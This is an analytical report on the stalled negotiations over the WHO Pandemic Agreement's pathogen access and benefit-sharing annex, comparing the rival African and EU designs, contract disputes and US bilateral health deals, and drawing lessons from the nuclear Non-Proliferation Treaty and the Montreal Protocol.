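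Governments have other ways to bring companies in. Under the treaty, they are asked to consider including terms on access for developing countries in the purchase contracts they fund. A state that buys or funds a new vaccine could insist that the manufacturer sign with the WHO. A state could also legally require companies on its territory to participate. Either approach would require governments to use their power over manufacturers to benefit other countries.

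A large producer state may not join. The United States did not take part in the vote to adopt the agreement. An American company could still sign a contract with the WHO, but even the agreement's mild language on trade would not bind the US government. If companies making 30% of the world's vaccine refused to sign, the WHO's minimum would fall from 10% to 7% of world production.

Staying out of the agreement might also appeal to some provider states. Because the WHO must distribute vaccine by need, a poor country outside the agreement could still have a strong claim to doses in a pandemic. It could also sell access to its viruses separately to a rich government or a company. Buyers may prefer such deals if they are cheaper than giving up 20% of production.

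### Can a trade in pathogens produce fair access?

Hampton and colleagues think better drafting would not solve the underlying problem. They were writing about an early draft, but most of their argument applies to any treaty that trades access to pathogens for vaccines.

They first point out that benefit-sharing has produced little money for conservation after three decades, and that no pandemic has tested the influenza contracts. The national reports under the Nagoya Protocol support the first point. The second is weaker evidence, because any new scheme would also start untested.

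They also object that trading viruses for benefits sets countries and companies against each other when both want to stop the pandemic, because suppliers try to get as much as possible from users, who try to give as little as possible. The unfinished annex fits this description. But countries were already competing for scarce vaccines before anyone linked them to virus samples, so removing the link would not end the competition.

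Their argument about incentives is harder to answer. As under the influenza framework, a country that shares a virus receives no more vaccine than an equally needy country that does not. Hampton and colleagues think this is unavoidable because rewarding countries for samples would favour those with the laboratories to find and sequence them. Countries that can make or buy their own vaccine gain even less from sharing. A country may also lose a great deal by reporting a new virus, as South Africa did. The agreement does not remove that risk, because Article 22 denies the WHO any authority to make a state accept travellers.

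One possible answer is that states trade only once, when they ratify, accepting a general duty to share in return for a general claim on vaccines, so they would not need a new reward for every sample. This works only if the annex creates a real duty to share and non-members cannot count on the same doses, and Article 12 guarantees neither condition.

Hampton and colleagues also raise the imbalance in bargaining power. The WHO has a small team of lawyers, while drug companies can afford large ones. In the influenza contracts, the companies obtained clauses that make their commitments easy to escape. Article 12 helps by fixing a minimum donation that a participating company cannot bargain down. The WHO would still have to negotiate prices, delivery dates and the circumstances in which a company can suspend deliveries, and any of these could undo the benefit of a fixed percentage.

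Their alternative is to separate the two problems. Countries would share pathogens because they face a common threat, and a permanent, reformed version of COVAX would supply vaccines according to need, whether or not a country had shared anything. A levy on drug companies could pay for the new COVAX, which would sign contracts with manufacturers early enough to be among the first buyers supplied.

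Defenders of the link reply that poorer states would lose their only leverage without it. Hampton and colleagues partly concede this when they call pathogen samples these states' "one and only bargaining chip", though they want a distribution system that makes such bargaining unnecessary. Appeals to solidarity did not bring donated vaccine in time in 2009 or stop rich countries from buying most of the early supply in 2021. A binding contract at least gives the WHO a claim that does not depend on a company's generosity in an emergency.

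The negotiations partly support this reply. Think Global Health describes the production share as a central African demand. Health Policy Watch reported that governments had weakened much of the agreement but kept the 20% share. Manufacturers and their governments might have accepted a similar share without any link to pathogens, but nothing in the earlier record suggests they would have offered one. The theoretical objection that a single provider has little leverage is also weaker when many states negotiate as a bloc.

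The defenders' argument is weaker where it treats a contract as a guarantee. COVAX also had binding commitments for far more vaccine than it delivered. A permanent COVAX would have the same weakness, since it would buy from factories whose governments could block exports, and it would also need those governments to impose a levy. Keeping the link therefore seems the safer choice for poorer states until someone has built and funded an alternative, though they would be unwise to count on the full 20%.

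Hampton and colleagues want a working system for distributing vaccine before anyone expects poorer countries to stop bargaining with their samples, whereas Article 12 requires access and benefits to start together. Starting them together means neither side has to trust the other first, but a dispute over any essential part of the annex can hold up the whole system.

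## The talks on the pathogen annex, 2021 to 2026

Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the PABS annex is ready, so the unfinished annex has held up the treaty since May 2025. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026), a bulletin on global health negotiations, calls this arrangement uncommon in international law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | A special session of the World Health Assembly decides to negotiate a pandemic treaty |
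| May 2024 | Negotiators miss their first deadline |
| May 2025 | The Assembly adopts the treaty without the annex |
| July 2025 | A working group starts on the annex |
| December 2025 | More than 80 states submit draft standard contracts, and the United States begins signing its own health agreements in Africa |
| May 2026 | The working group misses the deadline for the annex, and the Assembly gives it another year |
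| 6–17 July 2026 | The Africa Group and the European Union present rival designs |
| 2–13 November 2026 | The working group's ninth meeting ends without agreement |
| May 2027 | New deadline |

Governments met the 2025 deadline only by postponing the pathogen annex, the part they found hardest, which had already divided them a year earlier. Ravelo (2024) reports in *Are pandemic treaty negotiations dividing the Africa group?* that a few African countries moved towards the European Union's text on pathogen sharing in one of the last rounds of talks before the 2024 deadline, although the Africa Group normally negotiates as one. Governments still did not reach an agreement. The working group that took over the annex met on 30 days between November 2025 and 1 May 2026, according to the dates listed by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. On the last of those days, its members agreed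 that they needed more time, the WHO (2026) announced.

The ninth meeting ended the same way, though the mood was better. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits, and that the new French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, called the talks constructive. The group plans further rounds in January, February and March 2027. These accounts may overstate the progress, since people who chair or host negotiations have good reason to sound hopeful. In July, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had reported that many members thought they could finish within the year.

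### Two designs

For the first year of the annex talks, negotiators argued over clauses without agreeing on how the system would work. Khokhar, speaking from the developing countries' side, told a webinar that for two meetings those countries heard only rumours of a European design, until a negotiator from a developed country "took pity on us and presented it" (Health Policy Watch, *Developed Countries Propose Hybrid Model Ahead of Pandemic Agreement Talks*). The working group formally received that design in July 2026, along with one from the Africa Group.

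*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a Geneva Telegram briefing from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, compares the two. They have more in common than the mood of the talks suggested. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, WHO-recognised sequence databases, contracts that bind companies, and a permanent identifier for every sample. They differ mainly on who holds a sequence and what someone must sign before using it.

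Suppose a national laboratory in East Africa finds a new coronavirus in a patient and finishes reading its genome this morning.

Under the Africa Group's plan, *The Federated Model* (2026), the laboratory puts the sequence on a *node*, a server that the state runs itself or chooses from regional and international hosts. The WHO keeps only a catalogue of where the virus came from, what family it belongs to and which node has the file. A scientist in Boston who wants to study the virus registers once, under a real name, and accepts a data access agreement. The scientist then sends an analysis to the node, which runs it and returns the results, such as a family tree of the virus or a list of its mutations, but never the file itself. A vaccine company must do all this and also sign a contract with the WHO, promising to donate 10% of its production and supply another 10% at cost. A declared emergency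 would speed up authorisation but would not open the file to downloads.

Under the European Union's plan, which Spain presented in slides titled *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), a laboratory chooses a green, orange or red route for sharing a pathogen's genetic sequence. On the green route, the laboratory can upload the sequence to an open database. Scientists and vaccine companies can download it after accepting the terms of use, possibly without giving a name, and they take on no duty to share benefits. On the orange route, users get access after committing to sign a contract with the WHO later. On the red route, they have to sign the contract before they get access. A state could also make its own deal outside the system.

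| | Federated model | Hybrid model, green route | Hybrid model, red route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sequence is on day one | On a node the provider state has chosen | In a database the WHO recognises, which may be an open one | In a database the WHO recognises |
| What the scientist does | Registers, accepts terms and sends an analysis to the node | Clicks to accept terms and downloads the file | Signs a contract, then gets access |
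| What a vaccine company owes | 20% of production, under a contract it signed before access | Nothing, unless it has signed a contract for some other reason | Whatever its contract with the WHO requires |
| Whether anyone knows who has used it | Yes | Not if the database allows anonymous use | Yes |

### Would the federated model keep a sequence at home?

The Africa Group's argument that its design makes mass copying of sequences "structurally impossible rather than merely prohibited" is too strong for viruses. The results that can leave a node include *variant calls*, which list where a new virus differs from a known one. Anyone with the known genome and a complete list can reconstruct the new genome. A company designing an mRNA vaccine also needs the exact code for the protein it wants the immune system to recognise, so it would have to obtain at least that part of the sequence.

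The provider state would therefore depend on the terms the user had accepted, as it would with any database that registers its users. Those terms would still be useful, because the node would record each query and the results would carry the virus's identifier and the conditions attached to it. But the safeguard would be contractual, supplemented by a technical obstacle that offers less protection the shorter the genome is.

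Even the rule on downloads may have exceptions. Third World Network's *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (2026), a report by an advocacy group close to developing countries, describes a hub that blocks downloads of raw sequences unless the provider state permits them. If that version is adopted, a state could allow downloads by registered users who had accepted its terms, and the federated model would be much more like the European Union's red route.

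Critics, including the European Union, worry about speed. The Africa Group replies that a query takes about 5 to 30 minutes, and that a European network already works this way across 22 countries. But that network handles human genomes, which there are strong privacy reasons to keep in place, and European states had computing centres to build on. The speed of a query also depends on the node that receives it. States without their own node could use a regional one, but somebody would have to pay for it, and the Africa Group is asking for financial and technical support to strengthen its members' laboratories. An African delegate told Third World Network that existing research is biased against countries without such laboratories and computers. Keeping the analysis on local machines would give donors a reason to pay for some of this equipment.

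### Would the hybrid model leave providers a real choice?

The European Union promises that "No country is forced to share openly", and on paper the hybrid model gives a provider state more options than the federated one. But a state can enforce its conditions only if every other state with the same virus also sets them. Suppose five states have the virus and each independently has a 30% chance of choosing green. The chance that at least one does is 83%, and a company can then get the sequence from that state and ignore any that chose red.

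Orange has a different weakness, which is that the hybrid model sets no deadline for signing the contract and no consequence for a company that never signs. By the time a company was asked to sign, it might have a vaccine with buyers worldwide, and the provider state would have nothing left to withhold. Third World Network traces Orange to a European regulation that lets laboratories obtain a dangerous pathogen quickly in an emergency and settle the contract afterwards, but within a set period.

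The best argument for the hybrid model is that open databases already exist and scientists will go on using them. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Alexandra Finch, who manages a project for the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, as pointing out that researchers put sequences on several platforms in recent outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus. These included GenBank, which is open, and Pathoplexus, where contributors can restrict use of their data for a limited time. Finch thinks a hybrid system fits this reality best and could draw in a wider pool of benefits, but only with enforceable duties and identifiers that let people trace how others use the data. The green route includes such identifiers but does not impose enforceable duties.

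The federated model has the same problem. The Africa Group argues that nobody could create an open copy elsewhere, because sequences would be deposited only with recognised hosts. That would be true only if every country the virus reached, including those outside the treaty, followed the rule. If a coronavirus spread to the United States, for example, its sequence would be in GenBank within days.

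African governments at first wanted states to share all samples and sequences covered by a global system "exclusively" through that system, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*. In November 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, suggested in *Intergovernmental Working Group on the WHO Pandemic Agreement (IGWG)* (2026) that states should share them "primarily" through it. The South Centre does not speak for the Africa Group, so this may not reflect a change in the group's position, but a compromise would probably need a word like "primarily".

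WHO staff also presented a design in July, which they said combined members' ideas. It let laboratories pass samples to users outside the system and leave benefits for later negotiation. Third World Network found that some delegates on both sides thought it misrepresented their views, and the design attracted little interest.

### What tracing can prove

Both designs depend on a *persistent identifier*, a unique code assigned to a sample at the start and carried over to any sequence a laboratory reads from it. If everyone keeps the code attached, an official can follow the virus from the patient's country to a company. Buder notes that an identifier creates no legal obligation by itself. If there is a contract, someone can use the identifier as evidence to enforce it.

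It also becomes harder to show which sequence a product came from as development proceeds. A vaccine carries no code identifying its source, and if its designer chose a stretch that thousands of genomes share, that stretch could have come from any of them. The Africa Group therefore wants the annex to address intellectual property and *derivatives*, such as synthetic products developed from shared sequences. Otherwise a company could argue that it owes the system nothing because its product contains nothing the system supplied.

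The federated model makes this easier because its benefit-sharing duty is "origin neutral", meaning that a company owes the same 20% whichever country's virus it used. The WHO would need to show only that the company had used the system, which a signed contract does. The influenza contracts work in much the same way. Tracing would still help to catch companies that had not signed, and might tell a provider state what became of its sample, which some governments seem to want to know for its own sake.

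Developing countries object to anonymous downloads because the WHO would have to find thousands of unknown users and persuade them to honour obligations they could deny. Defenders of open databases answer that registration deters researchers. But Third World Network reports that Germany has repeatedly described GISAID, which registers its users, as open access. It also reports that Pathoplexus told the working group registration need not conflict with its values. If so, governments could require users to register without closing the databases, at least in those cases. They have much less control over the large open collections. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* describes imposing a single set of rules on every pathogen database in the world as technically and legally impossible.

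### Who signs what, and when

The contract dispute is older than the two designs and has proved harder to settle. In December 2025 the Africa Group, the Group for Equity and four other states asked the working group to start negotiating standard contracts at once, and submitted drafts. *Developing countries call for standard PABS contracts under Pandemic Agreement* (Shashikant and de Vito, 2025) quotes their position that this "important work cannot be deferred to the Conference of the Parties", the body that would run the treaty once it was in force. The Group for Equity has 33 members, including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, and all the states making the request together represent about 75% of the world's population.

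These states want the full contracts to be part of the annex. Under the alternative, Buder explains, the annex would set binding minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. A standard contract would let governments settle in advance the kind of clauses with which drug companies weakened their separate influenza contracts.

The European Union and other industrialised countries answered that requiring full contracts from every kind of user, from the earliest stage of research, could slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to get viruses elsewhere. This is a good objection to making a doctoral student sign the same contract as a multinational, but a weaker one to the design the Africa Group presented in July, in which researchers accept a data access agreement and only manufacturers sign contracts to provide a share of production. In its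 slides, the European Union also varies obligations by type of user, so the two sides may be closer on this point than either admits.

The hybrid model might appeal more to drug companies, which have complained of legal uncertainty over seasonal flu samples, because it includes a route without benefit-sharing. But it would also let each provider state choose a different route, so a company could face three sets of conditions on three samples of one virus. A single contract covering everything, signed in advance, would be more predictable. It would also require the company to give up a fifth of its production in a pandemic, which presumably matters more to the company than predictability.

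Demands for technology go further. African negotiators want non-exclusive licences for manufacturers in developing countries during public health emergencies, as well as annual payments from users, according to *Africa demands equity Pathogen Benefit-Sharing (PABS) as Global Deal Closes up*, from Uganda's public broadcaster, UBC. Article 12 mentions such licences only as an option. Manufacturers avoided these licences when the influenza framework gave them a choice, so a company required to license its technology might well refuse to sign at all. But a licence would be more useful than a promise of doses if the company's government banned exports.

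In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), the South Centre proposed that countries' obligations take effect only after a minimum level of participation by manufacturers. This would protect poorer states from having to share viruses before companies joined, since moving first has usually gone badly for them. It would also give manufacturers a veto. If the threshold were half of world vaccine production, a few large manufacturers that were content with open databases could keep the system from starting by declining to join.

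*WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries at the Assembly in May 2026 pressed for contracts that users sign at the time of access. According to Third World Network, Pakistan and others insisted that the decision to extend the talks should mention contracts. The decision is less specific than developing countries wanted, asking the working group to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder thinks this leaves less room for voluntary commitments. The wording does not settle the main dispute, because "to be negotiated" could equally describe separate deals with each company or a standard form. When the working group met again in September, virtually every regional bloc that spoke at the opening was still asking for binding contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan,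 2026).

Countries also disagree about when benefits should be shared. The European Union has partly accepted that some products should be shared in an international emergency that is not yet a pandemic, such as the Bundibugyo outbreak. But in September some developed countries wanted samples of pathogens that could cause such emergencies without committing to supply products during them, delegates told the advocacy group Third World Network (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). One delegate from a developing country replied that without contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations to share pathogen materials". This dispute may matter more than the 20% to a country with a deadly but local outbreak.

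### Enforcing benefits at the point of sale

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that works on access to medicines and other knowledge, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that access to pathogens is the wrong point at which to enforce benefit-sharing. Tying benefits to access gives no reliable leverage, Love argues, because states share pathogens non-exclusively and a company can find another source. He adds that the link hinders the scientific collaboration that produces vaccines quickly, and that tracing who used which sequence may not be practical.

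Love wants governments to act when a company asks for permission to sell its product. Suppose the company that used the East African coronavirus applies to market its vaccine in Germany. Under KEI's proposal, German law would require it to show a binding agreement with the WHO on access to the vaccine. The same requirement would apply to companies that had never used the PABS system, so nobody would need to know whether the company had found the sequence on a node, in GenBank or in its own laboratory.

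This criticism of the link is hard to answer, and it fits the theory of best-shot goods. Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, tried to answer it at the November meeting. "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access," its delegate argued in a speech reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). That is true, and a company with billions at stake may well give something in return for early samples and a clear legal position. But it may be unwilling to give up a fifth of its production for them when a usable sequence is free.

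The likelier reply is that the countries with the markets that companies most need are mostly rich, and they would have to impose the condition on their own manufacturers for the benefit of people elsewhere. In a pandemic, a German regulator that refused to approve a good vaccine because its maker had not signed a contract would be denying the vaccine to Germans. The company would know that the regulator was unlikely to refuse approval, so it could decline to sign. The condition would be more believable if governments applied it before a pandemic, for instance to companies that already sell other vaccines or receive public money for research. A company could also still sell in the United States, which would not have to follow the annex.

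Poorer states would also have to give up the link before they knew whether anyone would pass such laws. The same objection applied to a permanent COVAX, and it is just as strong here. But the two approaches are compatible. Love criticizes a system that depends *exclusively* on proving that a manufacturer used particular material. Governments could keep contracts for users of the PABS system and add a condition on sales for everyone else, which would remove much of a company's reason to avoid the system. Neither of the designs that governments proposed in July included such a condition.

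### The American agreements

The United States, which has one of the world's largest drug industries, took no part in writing the annex. It gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the meantime, it began negotiating directly with African governments that were calling for a single global system at the talks in Geneva. Health Policy Watch reported that the memoranda it proposed would give these governments health aid in exchange for pathogen information.

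Talks on a pandemic treaty had lasted four years when Kenya signed the first of the new health agreements with the United States on 4 December 2025. The working group was in session that week. The United States had announced its strategy for such agreements less than three months earlier. It promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years, and other African governments signed agreements within weeks.

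The comparison is less damning for the WHO than it looks, because two governments can agree faster than 190, especially when one pays for many of the other's clinics. The aid was also partly a return of earlier funding. Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* describes the exchange as pathogen access for the *resumption* of US health aid. A government that now gives samples for money it used to receive anyway has lost something, although a health minister with HIV patients to treat may have no better choice.

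A legal opinion described Kenya's draft as "not legally compliant" and raised constitutional objections. The South Centre opposed the proposed specimen-sharing agreement, arguing in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) that it would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic. PEPFAR is the American programme against HIV. Both criticisms concerned drafts, and a government may have obtained better terms on samples before it signed, or left those terms for a later agreement. The amounts of money are therefore easier to establish than exactly what each country will have to share.

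As payment for a virus, aid has one clear advantage over a share of future vaccine because it starts arriving before any outbreak, so the provider state does not have to trust a manufacturer during an emergency. The state does have to trust the donor to keep paying, and this donor had recently stopped. Aid also does not move the country up the queue for vaccine, and these negotiations started from a grievance about that queue.

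The United States asked for samples in the agreements, which is some evidence that samples have a price. The agreements don't show what that price is, because the aid also pays for American aims unrelated to new viruses, and Washington might have offered much of it anyway. Their effect on the annex is easier to predict, since they would weaken the leverage that provider states gain mostly by acting together. A company that could get an African virus through the United States would have less need of the PABS system. The hybrid model would allow such deals because it expressly leaves bilateral routes open, while the federated model would rule them out by allowing only one route to a sequence.

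### Why the annex is late

Negotiators give conflicting accounts of the delay. On 18 May 2026, the South Centre (2026) told the Assembly that the talks could have ended sooner if developing countries' proposals had been the basis of the work. European governments could say the same about their own proposals, since any text would have gone through faster if its opponents had accepted it. When the working group decided in March to continue its sixth meeting in April, some developing countries wanted the official report to record why, according to Third World Network. A source from a developing country told Third World Network that the European Union's earlier resistance to any contract on samples was only meant to complicate the talks. The accusation comes from an anonymous opponent, and the European Union's stated reason, that contracts slow research, is at least as plausible.

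The order of events suggests that the talks went wrong because governments, whoever was responsible, spent most of the first year drafting rules for a system whose basic design they had not agreed on. Developing countries had put forward contracts by December 2025, but the working group did not receive the two complete designs until July 2026, after it had missed its deadline.

By the end of September, governments had broadly agreed that a country that finds a dangerous pathogen should assess the risk, notify the WHO, make samples and sequences available through designated bodies, and attach identifiers to both. They also broadly accepted using a list together with a risk assessment to identify the relevant pathogens. They could not agree on whether states would be legally obliged to do any of this. Many developed countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen, while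 others wanted to assess the risk first, because a new virus found in remote wildlife may threaten nobody.

Even a choice between two phrases held up the talks. Most developed countries wanted the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential to say "including" before its list of categories, while many developing countries wanted "comprised of". With "including", a government might have to share something the list did not mention. "Comprised of" would fix both what the government owes and what companies owe in return. Negotiators have made progress on procedure but stalled over wording that sets obligations like these. This suggests that the technical difficulty of the subject, though real, is not the main cause of the delay.

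Turnover among the chairs has not helped the talks. One co-chair and two vice-chairs left after the July meeting. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that one of them, the Australian diplomat Madeleine Heywood, told colleagues that her baby had been six months old when the talks began and was now five and a half. But Amprou, who joined as co-chair in November, had led the last stage of the treaty talks, and most of the disputes predate any change of personnel.

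Some of the delay is deliberate. Several delegations told Third World Network in September that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A state that expects to live with the annex for decades can reasonably prefer a late agreement to a bad one. But delay hurts poorer countries more than vaccine companies. The companies can still download most of the sequences they need from open databases, while poorer countries have no claim on the resulting vaccines without the annex. If a new coronavirus appeared before May 2027, laboratories would probably publish its genome within days, as they did in January 2020, and the WHO would again have to ask governments and manufacturers for doses.

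## Two treaties that paid states to hold back: nuclear weapons and ozone

Pathogen deals mostly reward states for handing over samples, whereas two older treaties offered states benefits for holding back. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for promised help with nuclear power. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries agreed to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and richer countries later agreed to pay for the change. Both treaties have done much better than the pathogen deals, so bargaining over benefits does not always turn out as badly, although the benefits clearly mattered in only one of the two treaties.

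### Reactors in return for renouncing the bomb

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and in return gets the benefits in Article IV. According to the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, all members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. All members, including the nuclear powers, also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

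Article IV specifies no sum, supplier or deadline, so a government that wants a reactor still has to find a seller and pay. Article V was more specific, promising non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. No such service ever started, because interest in using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours died out.

The treaty backs this exchange with *safeguards*. A non-nuclear member must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme to make sure none goes into weapons. Members may export such material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear state only if safeguards apply, so the state receives this benefit only under inspection.

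The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but as Wasil and colleagues explain, its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Inspectors can evidently check declared material more easily than they can find hidden sites.

The nuclear treaty was in force within five years of the first drafts. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed those drafts in 1965, states began signing on 1 July 1968, and the treaty took effect in March 1970, once its three sponsors and forty other states had ratified it. The pandemic treaty, by contrast, is still not open for signature five years after governments decided to negotiate it. Both superpowers wanted the nuclear treaty, which helped. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation,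 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the wider system of inspections and export controls took decades to build.

Members also committed themselves for only 25 years at first, then extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. The treaty does not require a departing state to return the technology it received.

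### What kept states from building weapons

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Most of the evidence favours explanations for the difference other than Article IV, so it is weak support for the idea that benefit bargains work.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) find statistically that states with a security guarantee from an ally are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and they trace the effect in South Korea. Protected states often have dangerous neighbours, which would normally make a bomb more attractive, so a simple comparison of protected and unprotected states may understate the effect.

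Another explanation for states' restraint is pressure. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions look ineffective because the countries that start one anyway, and so face sanctions, are mostly those with the least to lose.

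Neither study directly tests what Article IV contributed. Many states may have wanted the treaty mainly because it would also bind their neighbours, a benefit that no payment from a third party could replace. Civil nuclear technology did sometimes matter because states could be threatened with losing it. In the mid-1970s, the United States pressed South Korea to drop its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, warning that American finance for a reactor and the wider alliance were both at stake. South Korea gave up the plant. The reactor had not led South Korea to renounce weapons, but its financing gave the United States additional leverage.

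Access to civil nuclear technology was also not limited to NPT members. India never joined the treaty and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, agreed to let its members sell India civil nuclear technology. A country that had joined in 1970 and kept its promise could reasonably question what it had gained from its restraint.

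Article IV is so vague that members still dispute whether others are honouring it. The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily complains that other countries have treated peaceful nuclear programmes with suspicion for decades. A US statement to an NPT conference, published as New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, rejects as "spurious" some states' claims that others are wrongly blocking their legitimate programmes. Both sources come from parties to the dispute, and the treaty contains no figure that an outsider could use to judge who is right.

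### When the benefit feeds the danger

A civil nuclear programme trains the people and can supply the materials that a weapons programme needs. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

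One reply is that an existing interest in weapons may partly explain the agreements, since a government that already wants the option of a bomb has an extra reason to seek civil help. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) finds the link between energy programmes and proliferation overstated overall. He accepts that energy programmes make a state more capable of building weapons, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly, because the state's reactors depend on foreign suppliers.

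The two findings are compatible. Fuhrmann measures assistance, while Miller looks at states with energy programmes, and both accept that civil technology increases a state's capabilities. Whether the state then builds a bomb depends on its enemies and on how much outside pressure it faces. South Korea fits Miller's account well. Even so, a benefit that brings its recipient closer to the forbidden activity needs far more supervision than one that does not. Pathogen deals have less of this problem, since a dose of vaccine does not help anyone make a dangerous virus.

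### The ozone treaty's first offer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolants in refrigerators and propellants in spray cans. They drift up and break down the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol set a timetable for cutting CFCs and similar chemicals.

The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) allowed a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per head to delay the cuts for ten years, provided its use did not exceed that level in the meantime. This allowance was generous for populous countries, which was a serious weakness in the treaty. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil alone could have doubled world CFC production from its 1986 level, even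 if all four obeyed the rules.

China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Together they had over a third of the world's people, and they were building their own CFC industries. By 1989 China had twelve factories and India had four. Both argued that they had not caused the problem, since rich countries, with less than a quarter of the world's population, had consumed 88% of the CFCs. They wanted rich countries to pay all the extra costs of switching away from CFCs.

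China and India also differed in ways that mattered later. China exported refrigerators and worried about losing markets, and its environment agency expected to gain money and influence by running the programme. In India, two-thirds of the users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find. India also feared depending on substitute chemicals it could not make. Indian critics of the treaty called this dependence green imperialism.

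### Paying the agreed incremental costs

Governments met in London in June 1990 to improve the offer and created the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries would pay for it according to the UN scale of contributions, with no country paying more than a quarter. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the fund's first three-year budget as $160 million, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain also openly tied part of its contribution to the holdouts, offering at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

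The Fund pays *agreed incremental costs*, meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. A refrigerator factory in India that has to stop using CFCs might spend $3 million on new equipment and $500,000 on a licence and retraining, while the replacement coolant adds $1 million to running costs over an agreed transition period. If the new equipment saves $400,000 in electricity, the incremental cost is $4.1 million. If the Fund accepts those figures, the owner should end up no worse off. The Fund would not pay for an unrelated plan to double the size of the factory.

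This is close to Barrett's advice to pay what cooperation costs, rather than what each holdout could demand. Countries can still disagree about much, so it matters who sits on the committee that approves projects. Its members are seven developing and seven industrialised countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or approve funding alone.

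The treaty also addresses who has to act first. It states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. If the money falls short, a country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply for that reason, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. A provider state under the PIP Framework has no comparable protection if the vaccine does not arrive.

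### The ban on trade with outsiders

Besides providing money, the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the original controlled substances from those countries, and from 1 January 1993 they had to ban exports to them. The treaty also provided for bans on importing products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators, and barred members from subsidising exports of technology for making them.

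The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined the treaty. By June 1990, its 60 members accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of the chemicals, so a country that stayed out cut itself off from most of the world market. This largely reversed the incentive in Barrett's tuna example, where outsiders gained more as the agreement succeeded.

A country could avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty. If it obeyed the controls and reported its data, the members could agree to trade with it as usual. The ban therefore penalized countries for continuing to use the chemicals freely, which is easier to defend than penalizing them for refusing to sign.

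### Why China and India joined

At the end of the London meeting, India's delegate said that the amended text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate also promised to recommend it. UNEP's record shows only these promises, although Pfluger writes that both countries signed that month. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, both before the export ban took effect.

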